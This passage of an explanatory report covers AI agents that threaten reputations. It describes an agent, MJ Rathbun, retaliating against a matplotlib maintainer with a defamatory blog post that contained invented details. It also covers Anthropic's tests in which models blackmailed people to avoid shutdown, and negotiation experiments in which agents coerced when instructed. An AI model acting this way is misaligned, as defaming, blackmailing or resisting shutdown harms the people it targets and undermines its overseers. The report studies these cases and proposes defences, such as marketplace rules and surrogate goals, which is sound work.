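| Kimi K2.6 | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

The two Claude models hardly ever made a threat, but they gained about as much as most of the other models against Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini. Across all models, runs without a threat scored at least as far above the fair-negotiation baseline as runs with one. Smith and colleagues therefore do not attribute the change in score to threats. A simpler explanation is that the coercion prompt forbade any concession, and two of the three targets gave in to an assistant that refused to compromise.

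Runs in which the first assistant filed reports on at least two turns scored 0.40 below the baseline. This does not prove that escalation backfires, because an assistant has the most reason to escalate when the target is already refusing. But it would make sense for escalation to backfire here, because a filed review could not be withdrawn, so the target could no longer protect its team lead by giving in.

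The experiment also gave the first assistant the power to damage a reputation and the instruction to coerce, so it tests how well agents use such power, not whether they would seek it. In the paper's other tests, where one agent had to approve another's work, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, outside any experiment, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent had submitted a change meant to make the code slightly faster. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any new contribution. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written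 about Shambaugh.

Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of several posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had researched his past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice. It claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that "research is weaponizable" and that blog posts leave a permanent record of bad behaviour.

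Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and he warns that agents could use the same methods for blackmail. The attack was closer to retaliation than to a coercive threat, because the agent published first and, in the passages Shambaugh quotes, did not offer to remove the post if he changed his mind. The post may still have pressured him and other maintainers who might expect similar treatment. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online, so a target who gives in to such pressure cannot count on the damage ending.

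A later part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* examines how independently the agent acted. The agent's activity log on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack published 8 hours in. A person therefore probably wasn't doing all the work by hand, but someone could still have ordered the attack.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator's statement appears in another part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent asked about comments on its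 code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent mentioned the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be an "asshole". It did not mention threats or attacks. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. In a later interview, Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he still considered the operator's account more likely than not.

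The operator's denial is self-interested, and nobody can check it against a full record of the agent's instructions. If the denial is true, an agent can damage someone's reputation with nothing obvious to gain. Threats from such agents would then be more credible than those of a calculating extortionist, who might back down when the target refuses.

Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to resist. He recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and published his own account within about a day. Human readers could compare the accusation with the public discussion of the code. He worried less about them than about other AI systems, such as a chatbot that an employer might ask to review his job application. When he asked chatbots to research the case, they often stopped the conversation, so he learned little about whether they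 would believe the attack.

He contrasts the agent with the news site *Ars Technica*, which published invented quotations attributed to him after a reporter used AI. The site retracted the article and the reporter apologised, since both had reputations to protect. An agent that nobody can trace to an owner has no such reason to correct a false report. A target can still discredit the accusation but can't hold the accuser to any promise.

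### Blackmail tests

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, AI models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs, among other harmful actions. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, as The Shamblog notes. The models threatened to reveal something true, and such threats are stronger when the audience can tell true reports from false ones. The tests showed that a model could use damaging information as leverage, but the rates come from models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

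Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used these tests in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on three versions of a set of written rules that included being honest and avoiding harm. Two of the three trained models took harmful actions in the tests somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Training a model to follow good general rules therefore doesn't reliably stop it from using harmful means under pressure. The result covers one small model and harmful actions in general, so it doesn't show how often leading models resort to blackmail.

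The closest recent rates come from Smith and colleagues, who explicitly told their agents to coerce. Across all the paper's environments, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All 21 threats came in the scheduling negotiations and involved a negative review or report. Judging from the published figures, the other four models made threats in roughly two thirds of their scheduling runs. Whether an agent will threaten someone's reputation when told to therefore depends greatly on the model. These rates are not comparable with those from the 2025 tests, in which models used blackmail without being told to coerce.

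### Feedback extortion in online marketplaces

Online marketplaces have dealt with threatened reports for years. eBay uses the term "feedback extortion" for cases such as a buyer threatening negative feedback unless the seller provides something not included in the original listing. A buyer may still complain about an item that never arrived and ask for a refund. The rule separates extortion from legitimate complaints by what is demanded, so the platform doesn't have to ban all conditional statements.

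If agent A tells agent B to grant a discount or be reported as a cheat, the message itself proves the threat. The platform hosting them can therefore punish A without finding out whether B is a cheat, which is often much harder. It could also give less weight to any report that A then files about B, though it should still investigate serious charges, because an extortionist may be telling the truth. Agents can evade a rule against such threats by sending them through a channel the platform cannot read, or by only hinting at them.

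Marketplaces have also changed who can report on whom, and when. eBay once let buyers and sellers rate each other, so a seller could answer a bad rating with another, and buyers who feared this had a reason to stay silent or give praise. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. Sellers could no longer retaliate with bad ratings, but buyers could still threaten sellers, and it became harder for sellers to warn one another about dishonest buyers.

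Airbnb, where hosts and guests review each other, chose a different remedy in 2014. It began hiding both reviews until each side had submitted one or the review period had ended, so that neither could base its review on the other's. The rule also weakens a demand for praise, because the person making the threat cannot check whether the other has complied before writing their own review. It does little against a demand for money, since a payment is visible straight away.

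Agent platforms could easily adopt hidden, simultaneous reports, because a program can collect both messages before releasing either. The delay would matter more than it does for holiday rentals, because agents may complete many deals within minutes and a cheat could find new victims while the first warning is still hidden. A short deadline for submitting reports would reduce that risk. None of these rules would deter an agent that can return under a new name after a penalty, so they also depend on linking agents to accountable owners.

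### Refusing or redirecting threats

An agent's owner can also prepare it for threats, for example by committing it never to give in. If the threatener knows and believes this, the threat is pointless. If the threatener doesn't know or believe it, or has instructions to carry out the threat regardless, the target suffers the harm. Firmness on both sides can also prevent agreement. In the scheduling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave up the slot, but most of its negotiations with coercive assistants ended without a meeting.

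Oesterheld and colleagues tested an alternative called a surrogate goal, which redirects threats towards something harmless. In their example, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting what she wants, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business isn't harmed. Alice has no reason to switch unless she believes the agent treats the two threats alike.

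Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether models responded to both in the same way. Fine-tuning the model worked much better than explaining this goal in a prompt. So did using separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. This three-step method had the fewest side effects in other situations. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, so newer ones may follow a plain prompt better.

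Surrogate goals only partly fit reputational threats. An agent can send a false message with almost no effort, so the harmless substitute would have to be just as easy to carry out. A competitor also gains when customers leave the target, and it would lose that gain if it carried out the substitute threat instead. Surrogate goals therefore work better against an extortionist that wants only a payment than against a competitor that benefits from the damage.
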